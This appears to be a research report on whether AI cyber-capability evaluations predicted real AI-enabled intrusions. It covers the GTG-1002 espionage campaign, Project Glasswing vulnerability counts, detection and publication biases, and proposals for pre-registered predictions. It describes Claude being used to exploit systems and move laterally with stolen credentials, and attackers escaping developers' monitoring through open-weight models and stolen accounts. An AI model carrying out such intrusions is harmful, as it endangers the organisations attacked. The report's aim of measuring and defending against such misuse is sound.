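Outsiders can verify very little of this account. Anthropic's report names no victims, includes no malicious addresses or files that other companies could look for in their own records, and does not identify the version of Claude the attackers used. Independent firms have examined the material from the Mexican breaches, but there is no comparable analysis of GTG-1002. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that organizations should use AI for defence, although publicizing the misuse of its own product could harm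 its reputation.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published a more sceptical analysis, Jiwon Lim's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. The paper accepts that the disclosure is significant but says only that an AI agent "reportedly" did most of the tasks. It treats the campaign as an exception, probably the work of a state-backed group with more resources than most attackers have. This criticism is more about how typical the campaign was than about whether it happened. The missing technical evidence weakens the 80 to 90% figure more than the claim that Claude took part, because Anthropic could see Claude's activity directly.

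### Claude's scores at the time

The most capable Claude models then available were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes Opus 4.1 as an updated version of Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, after Anthropic had detected the campaign and banned the accounts, so the attackers almost certainly did not use it.

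Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, evaluated the May models with Anthropic. Its *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52%). The challenges covered web exploitation, cryptography, software analysis and network attacks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that the evaluation ranged from separate capture-the-flag tasks to simulations of complex networks, and that Opus 4 had become markedly better at changing its approach when an attempt failed.

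A count of 31 solved challenges cannot be converted into a success rate against 30 organizations, so the testers' written judgement is easier to compare with the espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported better scores than earlier models had achieved, but the model still failed the most difficult challenges. Feedback from expert testers suggested that Sonnet 4.5 could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. If so, the earlier, lower-scoring models should not have been able to either. Yet by the time the card appeared, Anthropic's investigators had found one or more of those models doing most of the work in the campaign.

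Therefore, either the judgement was too low, or the testers and the investigators meant different things by "mostly autonomous". Both explanations are plausible. The testers may have meant a model that completes an operation without anyone's approval, which Claude did not do in GTG-1002. The attackers had built a framework for dividing up the work, and a person stepped in at the most difficult decisions. With that kind of help, a model that can't run an operation by itself can still do nearly all the work in one.

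Attackers can also tolerate a failure rate that would look poor in a test, because they may need only one success among many targets, as when a spy needs access to any one of several ministries. With a 13% chance of success per target, a group that tries 30 similar targets has a 99% chance of getting into at least one. At 5% per target, the chance is still 79%.

False claims have the opposite effect, making the tests easier than real attacks. In the capture-the-flag tasks of Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, a wrong flag earns no credit. In a real network, someone has to discover that a password does not work, and each failed login may alert the victim.

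If Anthropic's account is accurate, one campaign is enough to refute the claim that models of this level could not do most of the work in a real intrusion. Showing how inaccurate the scores were in general would require several campaigns with known models, including some in which attackers gave a model similar freedom and failed.

### Strong and weak stages

Developers' tests are usually organized by technical field, which makes them hard to compare with the stages of an attack. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, has separate categories for web, cryptography, software exploitation, reverse engineering and networks. Cyber ranges are more useful for this comparison because the model must complete one stage before it can attempt the next.

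AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours, it completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. So models were strong at isolated technical problems but less dependable when they had to solve many in sequence.

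This suggests that attackers would have used AI mostly to prepare attacks and less inside a victim's network. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned fit that pattern: about two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. But the agreement is meaningful only if the accounts avoided lateral movement because Claude was bad at it, and there is good evidence that this was not the reason.

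In GTG-1002, Claude tested stolen login details across internal systems and worked out what each one gave access to. This one case is enough to show that a model can help with lateral movement, even though 778 accounts did not use it this way. Laboratory results also support this. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5, using only a standard command line, could complete a simulation of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax in some trials, from reconnaissance to data theft. The older Sonnet 3.5 needed a special toolkit to handle the technical details, and without it the model misjudged the situation and stopped.

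AISI's test results can be misread in a similar way. In AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model failed to complete a range built around industrial control systems because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. The failure therefore did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model later completed that range.

Many attackers also did not need a model at the later stages. Someone with a working password can log in, and free tools for exploring networks have existed for years. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, so much of the work that AI did for the 832 accounts was unnecessary for a typical break-in. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that attackers typically combine AI with traditional tools and may use different models at different points in an operation. A stage missing from Anthropic's logs may therefore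 appear in another company's.

Other attackers didn't ask Claude for help with lateral movement because they never gained access to a victim's network. If only 100 of the 832 accounts belonged to someone with such access, the 54 that used Claude for lateral movement would be 54% of those who had any use for it, instead of 6.5% of all accounts. Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts had such access, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between 6.5% and 54%, or higher.

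To separate inability from lack of need, researchers would have to look only at accounts with access to a network and count how many asked for help with the next stage, how often the model refused, and how often its help worked. Anthropic probably has some of this information in its logs. Without such counts, the published percentages neither confirm nor contradict the weaknesses the tests found.

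### The time from test to attack

If attacks reliably followed test results by a year, for example, defenders could use a new score as a warning. The table pairs some early test results with the first reported comparable uses by attackers. There may be earlier test results or earlier uses that it doesn't include.

| Capability | Test result | Recorded use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting phishing messages | GPT-4, March 2023 | State-backed groups, reported February 2024 | At most 11 months |
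| Exploiting flaws in real software, with human approval | GPT-4 agent, April 2024 | GTG-1002, September 2025 | 17 months |
| The same, without human approval | GPT-4 agent, April 2024 | The exploit_agent system, reported by Google in November 2026 | 31 months |
| Finding an unknown flaw | GPT-4 agent on a real website, February 2024 | Login-bypass exploit, reported by Google in May 2026 | 27 months |
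| Attacking several machines in sequence with standard tools | Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | GTG-1002, September 2025 | About zero |
| Taking over a whole network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | PaperCut campaign, from 31 August 2026 | About 5 months |

The intervals range from zero to more than two and a half years, which is too wide for a forecast. Some of the pairs are also poor matches. Fang and colleagues' agent found a flaw in a neglected website, while the login-bypass exploit affected a popular administration tool. A fairer test date for that row would be later, which would shorten the interval. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, so that case is little help in estimating how soon anyone could misuse Mythos Preview.

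The value in the last row could even be negative. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report gained full control of a victim's cloud system with Claude's help. Anthropic says only that its cases took place between December 2025 and August 2026. If that breach happened before April, attackers achieved something comparable before AISI saw a model complete its network.

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions of "autonomous". Anthropic described GTG-1002 as the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", even though people approved the exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the theft of data. Google's November 2026 definition is stricter about human involvement but covers only the steps up to gaining access.

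GTG-1002 does not meet Google's definition because a person approved each exploit. The exploit_agent system meets it, but Google did not show that the system could do what Claude did inside victims' networks after the GTG-1002 exploits. The interval from the GPT-4 test in April 2024 is therefore 17 months by Anthropic's standard and 31 months by Google's. The intervals differ by 14 months because the two companies were timing different events, not because attackers needed the extra time to acquire a single ability.

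A stricter definition could also require AI to choose the victims and make money from the attack. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people still made those decisions, so under that definition the interval has not ended. Anyone using test results as an early warning has to choose the definition before looking at the cases, because otherwise they could pick one that gives almost any interval they want.

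Publication delays also affect the dates. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant investigated the six-hour credential campaign in the second quarter of 2026, but Google described it only in September. Attackers may also have used a method for months before anyone noticed, which would make the measured interval too long. The interval can also be too short, because models may have had a capability well before researchers tested it and published the first result.

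The date of the first known case is also a poor guide to when a practice becomes common, which matters more for the total harm. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported in March 2026, six months after GTG-1002, that attackers' use of AI agents was experimental and "not yet observed at scale", held back by unreliable results and operational risk. By September, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's operating model had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the same scaffolding. This suggests that fairly wide adoption came about a year after the first recorded case, at least among the attackers Anthropic chose to describe. However, Microsoft and Anthropic see different attackers, which could explain part of the change between their reports.

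### The highest-scoring models

Anthropic's most capable models did not appear in the most serious intrusions, although we would expect them to if a high score meant a high risk of misuse. By September 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse of these models it had reported was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

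Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as much less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. Yet the Claude model with the highest cyber score ranks last by recorded hacking cases.

The absence of recorded cases does not refute the scores, because the scores describe what happens under conditions that attackers could not meet. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organizations, and its safeguards further limit what users can do with such a model. The absence of cases means either that these conditions did not occur or that nobody detected them, so it does not show what a criminal would have achieved with unrestricted access.

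If a model has few users, there are likely to be no recorded intrusions involving it, even without safeguards. For example, if one account in 20,000 normally belongs to a hacker and 2,000 people have access to a restricted model, the expected number of hackers among them is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that there are none. Vetting users would raise that chance further. Finding no hackers would be much more surprising if two million people had access.

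Time also matters because Anthropic's published hacking cases end in August, less than five months after it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Several of the intervals in the table are much longer, even though attackers had wide access to the models involved.

Results from authorized users offer a better check on these scores than a lack of crimes. CSIS reports that in testing, Mythos Preview developed working exploits 72.4% of the time and identified thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in real software. Software makers can confirm such flaws without relying on a benchmark. Confirmation would support the claim that the model can find them, but not that it can break into a well-defended organization, which AISI had not tested either. Evidence against the scores would have to come from the same conditions, such as skilled users with full access repeatedly failing at tasks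 like those in AISI's range.

### Confirmation, or faster versions of old attacks?

Anthropic reads the events as confirming what its tests had indicated. In its November 2025 report, the company says it had predicted that these capabilities would keep developing, and that the speed of the change stood out. It concludes that the barriers to sophisticated attacks have fallen substantially. In its September 2026 report, it makes the stronger claim that individuals can now run campaigns that used to require teams.

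CSIS sees mainly familiar attacks that AI has made faster and cheaper. Lim describes autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" and considers the breaches of Mexican government agencies more representative than GTG-1002. In the Mexican breaches, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT but directed every stage. She also cites CrowdStrike's assessment that LAMEHUG, malware that contacted a model while running, was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

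The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic itself calls the attacks in its September report "familiar", and CSIS accepts that AI reduces the time and labour an attack requires. They disagree mainly about which of these facts a capability score should predict.

Cheaper labour matters to a forecast of harm even if attackers' methods stay the same. In SaferAI's formula, an attacker who can make twice as many attempts does twice the damage, other things being equal. In the Mexican case, for example, a single person breached nine agencies. The agencies lost their data even though, as CSIS rightly says, the attack was not autonomous. The use of old techniques is therefore a good argument against claims that AI has invented new kinds of attack, but a much weaker one against claims that it will increase the number of successful attacks.

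The PaperCut campaign and Google's November announcement, which came too late for CSIS to consider, have weakened the sceptical view of autonomy. CSIS's statement that AI was not producing previously unknown exploits at scale has also become harder to defend. For example, GTG-10007's AI workflows kept finding possible new flaws, though Anthropic does not say how many were real.

The sceptics' stronger objections are that there are few cases and no comparison group. None of the five comparisons shows that attackers with a higher-scoring model succeeded more often than similar attackers with a lower-scoring one, which is what someone using the scores as a forecast most needs to know.

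The two sides also disagree about who benefits most, and future cases could show which is right. CSIS, citing CrowdStrike, expects the largest gains among moderately resourced groups, which can recognize and correct a model's mistakes. Less skilled attackers often can't, and well-equipped states already had most of the abilities. Anthropic emphasizes lone attackers such as the French-speaking hacktivist. Beginners with AI should keep failing at the point where someone has to notice an error if CSIS is right, but should increasingly reach stages of an intrusion that they could not reach before if Anthropic is right. Investigators could check this by recording each attacker's experience separately from the result of the attack, so that a successful break-in did not itself count as evidence of skill.

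## Why the published record can mislead, and what corrects it

The number of AI-enabled intrusions that reach the public is the product of four quantities:

published cases = intrusions × share using AI × detection probability × chance of publication

Detection probability is the chance that someone notices an AI-enabled attack and recognizes it as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers carry out 10,000 intrusions in a year and use AI in 20% of them. Investigators detect 10% of those 2,000 cases and publish 5% of what they detect, so the public hears of 10. The next year it hears of 40. Attackers may have started using AI in 80% of intrusions, or the detection and publication rates may each have doubled while attackers' use of AI stayed the same.

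The formula leaves out false positives, which are cases wrongly attributed to AI, and it simplifies the route to publication. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an event and a public incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the case must fit the database's definitions. If each filter let through 70% of the cases that reached it, about 12% of all cases would enter the database.

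Nobody knows what share of AI-enabled intrusions reaches the published record, but figures for other cybercrime suggest that the missing share could be very large. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) measured the effect of incomplete coverage for one kind of ransomware, DeadBolt. With a nearly complete view of victims' payments, the researchers estimated its revenue at $2.47 million, 39 times the estimate of about $63,000 based on two popular internet scanning services.

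### When better detection looks like worse attackers

Improved detection can change the apparent mix of attackers as well as their apparent number. In another invented example, 1,000 accounts misuse a model, and 333 of them are higher-risk. The developer detects 20% of both kinds, or 67 higher-risk and 133 low-risk accounts. The higher-risk share of detected accounts is about 33%, the same as in the whole group.

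The developer then gets better at spotting higher-risk accounts and detects 170 of them (51%), but still finds only 133 of the low-risk ones. The total detected has grown by half, from 200 to 303, and the higher-risk share is now 56%, even though no account holder has changed their behaviour.

These percentages match the rise that Guru and colleagues reported among the accounts Anthropic banned. They accept that better detection may explain part of that rise. The example doesn't show that it explains all of it, which would require detection of higher-risk accounts to have improved 2.5-fold relative to detection of low-risk ones within months. If it had improved only from 20% to 30%, higher-risk accounts would have reached 43% of those banned, and something else would have to explain the rest of the rise.

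Guru and colleagues also point out that more accounts asked for help with work inside a victim's network. This is weaker support than it seems, since a detector that has improved at recognizing such requests will find more of them. Later data will probably have the same problem, because Anthropic has used the study's results to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers. This should raise those attackers' share of future bans even if their share of all misuse stays the same.

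Anthropic could check this by running one fixed version of its detectors over the logs from both periods, if it has kept them. If the higher-risk share still rose, the change in detectors could not be the reason. To estimate the detection probability, the company could have testers open accounts and imitate different kinds of misuse, then count how many of the accounts its investigators catch. Outsiders can do neither, so they would need Anthropic to publish the results.

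### Missing denominators

The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving vehicles, whose manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to the American road-safety regulator. The regulator recorded 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the researchers estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

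The framework therefore estimates harm and exposure separately. Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur, such as miles driven or attacks attempted. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two consecutive periods and compares how much each grew.

Mengesha and colleagues classify a trend by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. The trend is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if only exposure is rising, "concentrating" if only harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The analyst abstains when the evidence is too weak to choose, for example when experts' plausible values for a quantity differ by more than a factor of 100.

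The researchers abstained when they applied the framework to AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. They asked how many of the attacked firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach as a result. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, mainly using Verizon's annual breach reports.

Verizon's data do not show whether breaches at large financial firms rose or fell, because the size of the firm was unknown in about 70% of the financial sector's breaches. Breaches known to be at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. If a tenth of the unknown cases were at large firms in both years, the total for large firms fell from about 182 to 139. If the proportion was a tenth in the first year and a fifth in the second, the total rose from about 182 to 228.

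Exposure was even harder to estimate because the researchers needed the number of attacks on these firms, including failed and undetected ones. They could estimate that there were 1,500 to 2,500 such firms worldwide, but not how often each was attacked. They also had no figures that separated attacks by AI use. They assumed that attackers used AI in some way in practically every sophisticated attack on the sector. Under that assumption, "AI-enabled attacks" means little more than "attacks", so the researchers could have learned little about AI even from a clear trend.

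Mengesha and colleagues suggest that government authorities, to which financial firms must report breaches, may hold enough data for a classification. But the authorities would still lack data on failed attempts, which victims seldom report. Failures can be counted in sources that record every attempt, such as honeypots, and in cases where a capability test caused an accident, because the developer knows how many times it ran the model.

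### Attacks that would have happened anyway

Even a complete count of AI-enabled intrusions would not show how many happened because of AI. That requires the attributable share:

attributable share = (actual intrusions − intrusions without AI) ÷ actual intrusions

"Intrusions without AI" here means the number that would have taken place if attackers had not had AI, not the number in which they didn't use it. For example, attackers might carry out 1,000 intrusions and use AI in 300. If they had not had AI, they would have carried out 950. The share of intrusions in which attackers used AI is 30%, but the attributable share is only 5%, because they would have carried out most of the 300 another way.

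Case reports can supply some of the 300, but not the 950. An investigator may establish that a model wrote an exploit without knowing whether the attacker would otherwise have bought one or chosen an easier target. The share of harm attributable to AI may also differ from the share of intrusions attributable to it, since someone who would have broken in anyway might steal far more data with AI.

Researchers could estimate the missing number by comparing similar attackers with different access to AI. For instance, when a developer bans a group's accounts, researchers could check whether that group's attacks decline relative to those of similar groups that kept their accounts. This would probably underestimate AI's effect, because a banned group can switch to another model.

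### The surge in vulnerabilities

Even when people are known to have used AI, it is hard to tell what effects it caused. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations published as CVEs, which are entries in a standard public catalogue. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

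The surge coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. The software library curl provides some evidence for this. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so this result may not apply to less scrutinized software.

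Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the old and new models the same code and budget. Without such a test, Epoch AI thinks the new model's advantage in finding flaws may come mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The same problem arises with attackers. If a criminal group gets a better model and also spends ten times as much on computing, a rise in its successes does not show how much the better model contributed.

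The published totals for Glasswing also show how much depends on what people count:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities found by Anthropic and about 50 partners by 22 May | Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) |
| At least 129,000 | Verified vulnerabilities of any severity found by partners, April to July | CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* |
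| 5,500 | Vulnerabilities from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, April to October | CNA |
| 37,966 | Findings reported by Anthropic, including about 1,654 duplicates and 419 that it withdrew | VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) |
| 442 | CVEs attributable to Anthropic by 9 November | VulnCheck |
| 5,087 | Vulnerabilities that Anthropic identified in 680 open-source projects, reported on 30 November | EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) |

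The 129,000 figure comes from 33 organizations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the organizations that supplied figures searched harder or found more than the others. The drop from 5,500 to 5,087 is puzzling if both figures describe the same scanning, though Anthropic may have removed duplicates or changed its definition.

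Counts of repaired flaws vary even more, and a reader could judge Project Glasswing a failure or a success depending on which count they saw first. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found only 217 of Anthropic's findings marked as fixed. The standfirst of *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents this figure as the result of the whole project. But Punto Informatico had already reported more than 9,300 patches for flaws found by Anthropic and its partners combined. By 30 November, Anthropic's confirmed open-source fixes had reached 629, according to EconoTimes.

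As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, which is the most relevant figure for a comparison with real attacks. The other 440 were not necessarily harmless, because software makers may have fixed them before attackers could act, which was the purpose of the project. The figure also doesn't show whether the attackers in the two known cases used AI.

The 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, too few to account for the broader increase in vulnerabilities that year. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. Glasswing partners may have published other discoveries under their own names, so the project's total share could exceed 0.5%.

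### Commercial motives

Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. The security researcher Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. He also rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's analysis leaves open how much the model contributed, so it supports his objection about the withheld details more than his rejection of the claim about Mythos.

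Commercial motives can bias the record in either direction. A developer may publicize a dramatic case because it makes the model look powerful and the company vigilant, or keep quiet about an embarrassing one. Security firms benefit from alarm about attacks, but a firm that sells vulnerability data may also benefit from showing that a competitor's numbers are inflated. In the formula, these motives mainly affect the chance of publication. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that developers share findings from their logs only when it is in their interest, which would make the published cases a poor sample of the logged ones.

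*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses a similar conflict of interest. Three authors work for the testing company Irregular, and some of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. The independent reviewers received this disclosure before they started. RAND, which organized the review, asked them to check whether the method favoured the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

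Publishers of threat-intelligence reports could disclose what might bias their reports and give outside reviewers a random sample of unpublished cases. Disclosure alone shows only which way a report might lean. With the sample, reviewers could also estimate how much the published cases differ from the rest.

### Attackers outside the developers' view

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer gets no logs when attackers run it themselves. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave developers' services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards get too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

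If attackers move from developers' services to open-weight models, detected intrusions could fall even as actual intrusions rise. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-enabled intrusions in one year, 800 using developers' services and 200 using open-weight models. Investigators detect 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, or 164 cases. The next year there are 2,000 intrusions, 600 using developers' services and 1,400 using open-weight models. At the same detection rates, investigators find 148 cases. Intrusions have doubled, but detected cases have fallen by about 10%.

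Attackers can hide behind stolen accounts even on developers' own services, and according to Help Net Security, criminals resell access to these accounts through underground shops. In one case, a botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before anyone revoked them. The exploit_agent system that Google found used both leading commercial models and locally run models, so no single developer could have seen all its work.

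For now, other evidence makes up for some of this loss. Google's analysts say the open-source attack tools now in use sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces in network traffic and code. In November 2026, the FBI warned about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used against several sectors since at least August. But Google expects such tools to become stealthier. If Google is right, detection could first rise as investigators learn to recognize the traces and then fall as the traces disappear.

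### Safeguards that prevent the predicted events

A high capability score can lead a developer to prevent the attacks that the score seems to predict. Anthropic blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models in real time. In October 2026, it set out three tiers of access for vetted security teams, with the fewest restrictions for organizations that test critical systems such as power grids. If these measures work, someone who only compares scores with recorded intrusions might wrongly conclude that better hacking ability makes a model safer.

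Statisticians can correct the correlation between SAT scores and college grades for selective admissions because they know which scores got students admitted. But nobody knows how many attackers a developer's safeguards deterred or what those attackers would have achieved. Developers could publish the number of malicious requests they blocked, but that number wouldn't measure how many intrusions they prevented, because a blocked attacker may have tried ten more times, used another model or been incapable of completing the attack.

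A model with a similar score and no effective safeguards would allow a fairer check. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, may be one. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it as capable as the Mythos Preview of April 2026. He describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used it to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, so the experiment is evidence of capability but not of actual harm. If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview, the intrusions that follow its release are better evidence of what such a score means than the absence of attacks with a restricted model.

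Safeguards can also hinder the investigators who compile the record. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on advanced Claude models blocked Hugging Face's reverse engineering as a suspected attack while the company, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own servers. It used open-weight models instead. A smaller victim without the expertise to do this might have learned less about the break-in.

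### Trends and overlapping sources

Comparing two periods can cancel out some errors. If investigators detect and publish the same proportion of cases in both periods, the ratio of published counts equals the ratio of true counts, however small that proportion is. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this to classify trends from incomplete data, provided the sources of bias stay stable.

For AI-enabled intrusions, that condition rarely holds, because detectors improve, attackers change models and companies revise what they publish. But the trend in published cases can still give a minimum for the true increase. If published cases rise tenfold and the detection probability started at 20%, better detection can explain at most a fivefold rise, because the probability can't exceed 100%. If publication practices and the number of false positives have not changed, the true number of intrusions must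 have at least doubled. Analysts could report this minimum instead of treating the whole increase as real.

Another method estimates the missing cases from the overlap between two sources. Biologists use it to count animals: they tag some, release them, catch a second group and see how many carry tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

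estimated total = cases in source A × cases in source B ÷ cases in both

If a developer finds 60 AI-enabled intrusions, incident responders find 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300. The two sources together found 100 different cases, so they missed about 200.

The estimate assumes that every intrusion is equally likely to appear in a given source and that the sources find cases independently. If careless attackers are easier for both sources to spot, the overlap is too large, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if the overlap is too small because the developer sees only users of its own service and the responders mostly see users of open-weight models.

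Studies of denial-of-service attacks suggest such problems are common. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared industry data with four academic monitoring systems. Targets recorded by the security company Netscout overlapped by only 2% to 6% with those of each academic system. This was partly because the academic systems watch for particular types of attack, while Netscout records all types. Larger attacks that combined several methods were also more likely to appear in every source, so some attacks were more likely to be detected than others.

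Public reports of AI-enabled intrusions often leave out the victim's name, the dates and the technical traces, so companies may be unable to tell when they are describing the same attack. Some data for estimating a detection rate may already exist. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes Claude Code sessions found in attackers' logs. Anthropic could search its own records for these sessions, and the proportion it had already flagged would give a rough detection rate, although only for careless attackers.

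Regular matching would require a trusted body that could receive confidential details from companies. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an exchange to combine evidence from AI developers, cloud companies and others. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing incidents and other information second in importance, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness.

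### Coded incident datasets

In a coded dataset, researchers classify every case by the same written rules, so readers can see what a total includes. *FragBench* (2026) catalogues 24 cyberattack campaigns that people have linked to AI. In 13, someone directly observed the attackers using a model. In another five, a company inferred model use or researchers found it only in malware that nobody had seen in a real attack. The remaining six are unconfirmed. The total is therefore 13, 18 or 24, depending on the standard of proof.

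Good coding also removes duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from three databases into 9,001 incidents of all kinds involving AI, from January 2016 to September 2026. On a sample of 100, the study's coding agreed closely with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Such agreement shows that the coding rules are clear, but it doesn't show that the news stories being coded are accurate.

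Labels may also work less well on cases from a different source. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) classified 6,639 incidents by type of security risk, then applied the same categories to 46 separately collected incidents involving AI agents. The second set reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. The small sample and the different kinds of incident could explain much of the low figure, but it is still a reason to test a coding scheme on new sources before using it to compare them. Coding schemes also cannot correct for unreported intrusions.

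### Reporting laws

A legal duty to report could raise the chance that a case is recorded and make that chance more stable from year to year, as it has for self-driving vehicles. Current AI laws do much less to help the study of intrusions. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. The reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them.

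California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a few leading developers. The laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require public disclosure. A criminal who used an open-weight model to break into a small company could easily fall outside both laws.

To help check capability scores, a reporting system would have to collect reports from victims of intrusions as well as from AI developers. The form could record whether investigators directly observed AI use, inferred it, ruled it out or could not tell. Authorities could then publish yearly totals without naming victims. The total would probably jump in the first year because more victims would be reporting, so analysts should measure trends only from the second year.

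### Predictions registered in advance

Even with these remedies, people can still decide after the fact what a score predicted, as a 2026 dispute over open-weight models shows. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos Preview. After the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert wrote that such warnings were "a falsifiable prediction" that was set to fail. More than a month had passed with little public sign of change, and he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even with an open-weight Mythos.

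A few weeks later, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks that people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he should have been more specific about what he meant by "fine". The word "disaster" was no clearer, and neither side had specified an event, a deadline or a data source, so each could interpret the same month in its own favour.

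A prospective test would fix these terms before anyone could know the outcome. The following entry, for an invented model, could go into a public register on the day of release:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | The model completes a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts; its predecessor completed it in none |
| Prediction | In at least one real intrusion, the model will move between a victim's machines without human approval of each step |
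| Period | Intrusions within 12 months of release, with 6 more months for investigators to publish them |
| Accepted evidence | Logs or captured files that show the model's actions, but not speed or coding style alone |
| Expected detection | Investigators will document about 10% of such intrusions |
| Access condition | No result if the developer restricts the model to vetted organizations for more than half the period |
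| Judges | Two coders who do not know the model's score |
| Forecasts | 70% from forecasters who saw the score; 40% from forecasters with the same information except the score |

The expected detection rate determines how to interpret a lack of published cases. If there were 30 AI-enabled intrusions and investigators had a 10% chance of documenting each one, there would be a 96% chance of at least one published case. Finding none would be good evidence that there were fewer than 30. But if there were only five, the chance of finding none would be 59%, so an empty record could not rule out a small number of intrusions.

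Judges could grade forecasts of intrusions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the predicted intrusion occurs, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36. If it doesn't occur, the 70% forecast scores 0.49 and the 40% forecast scores 0.16.

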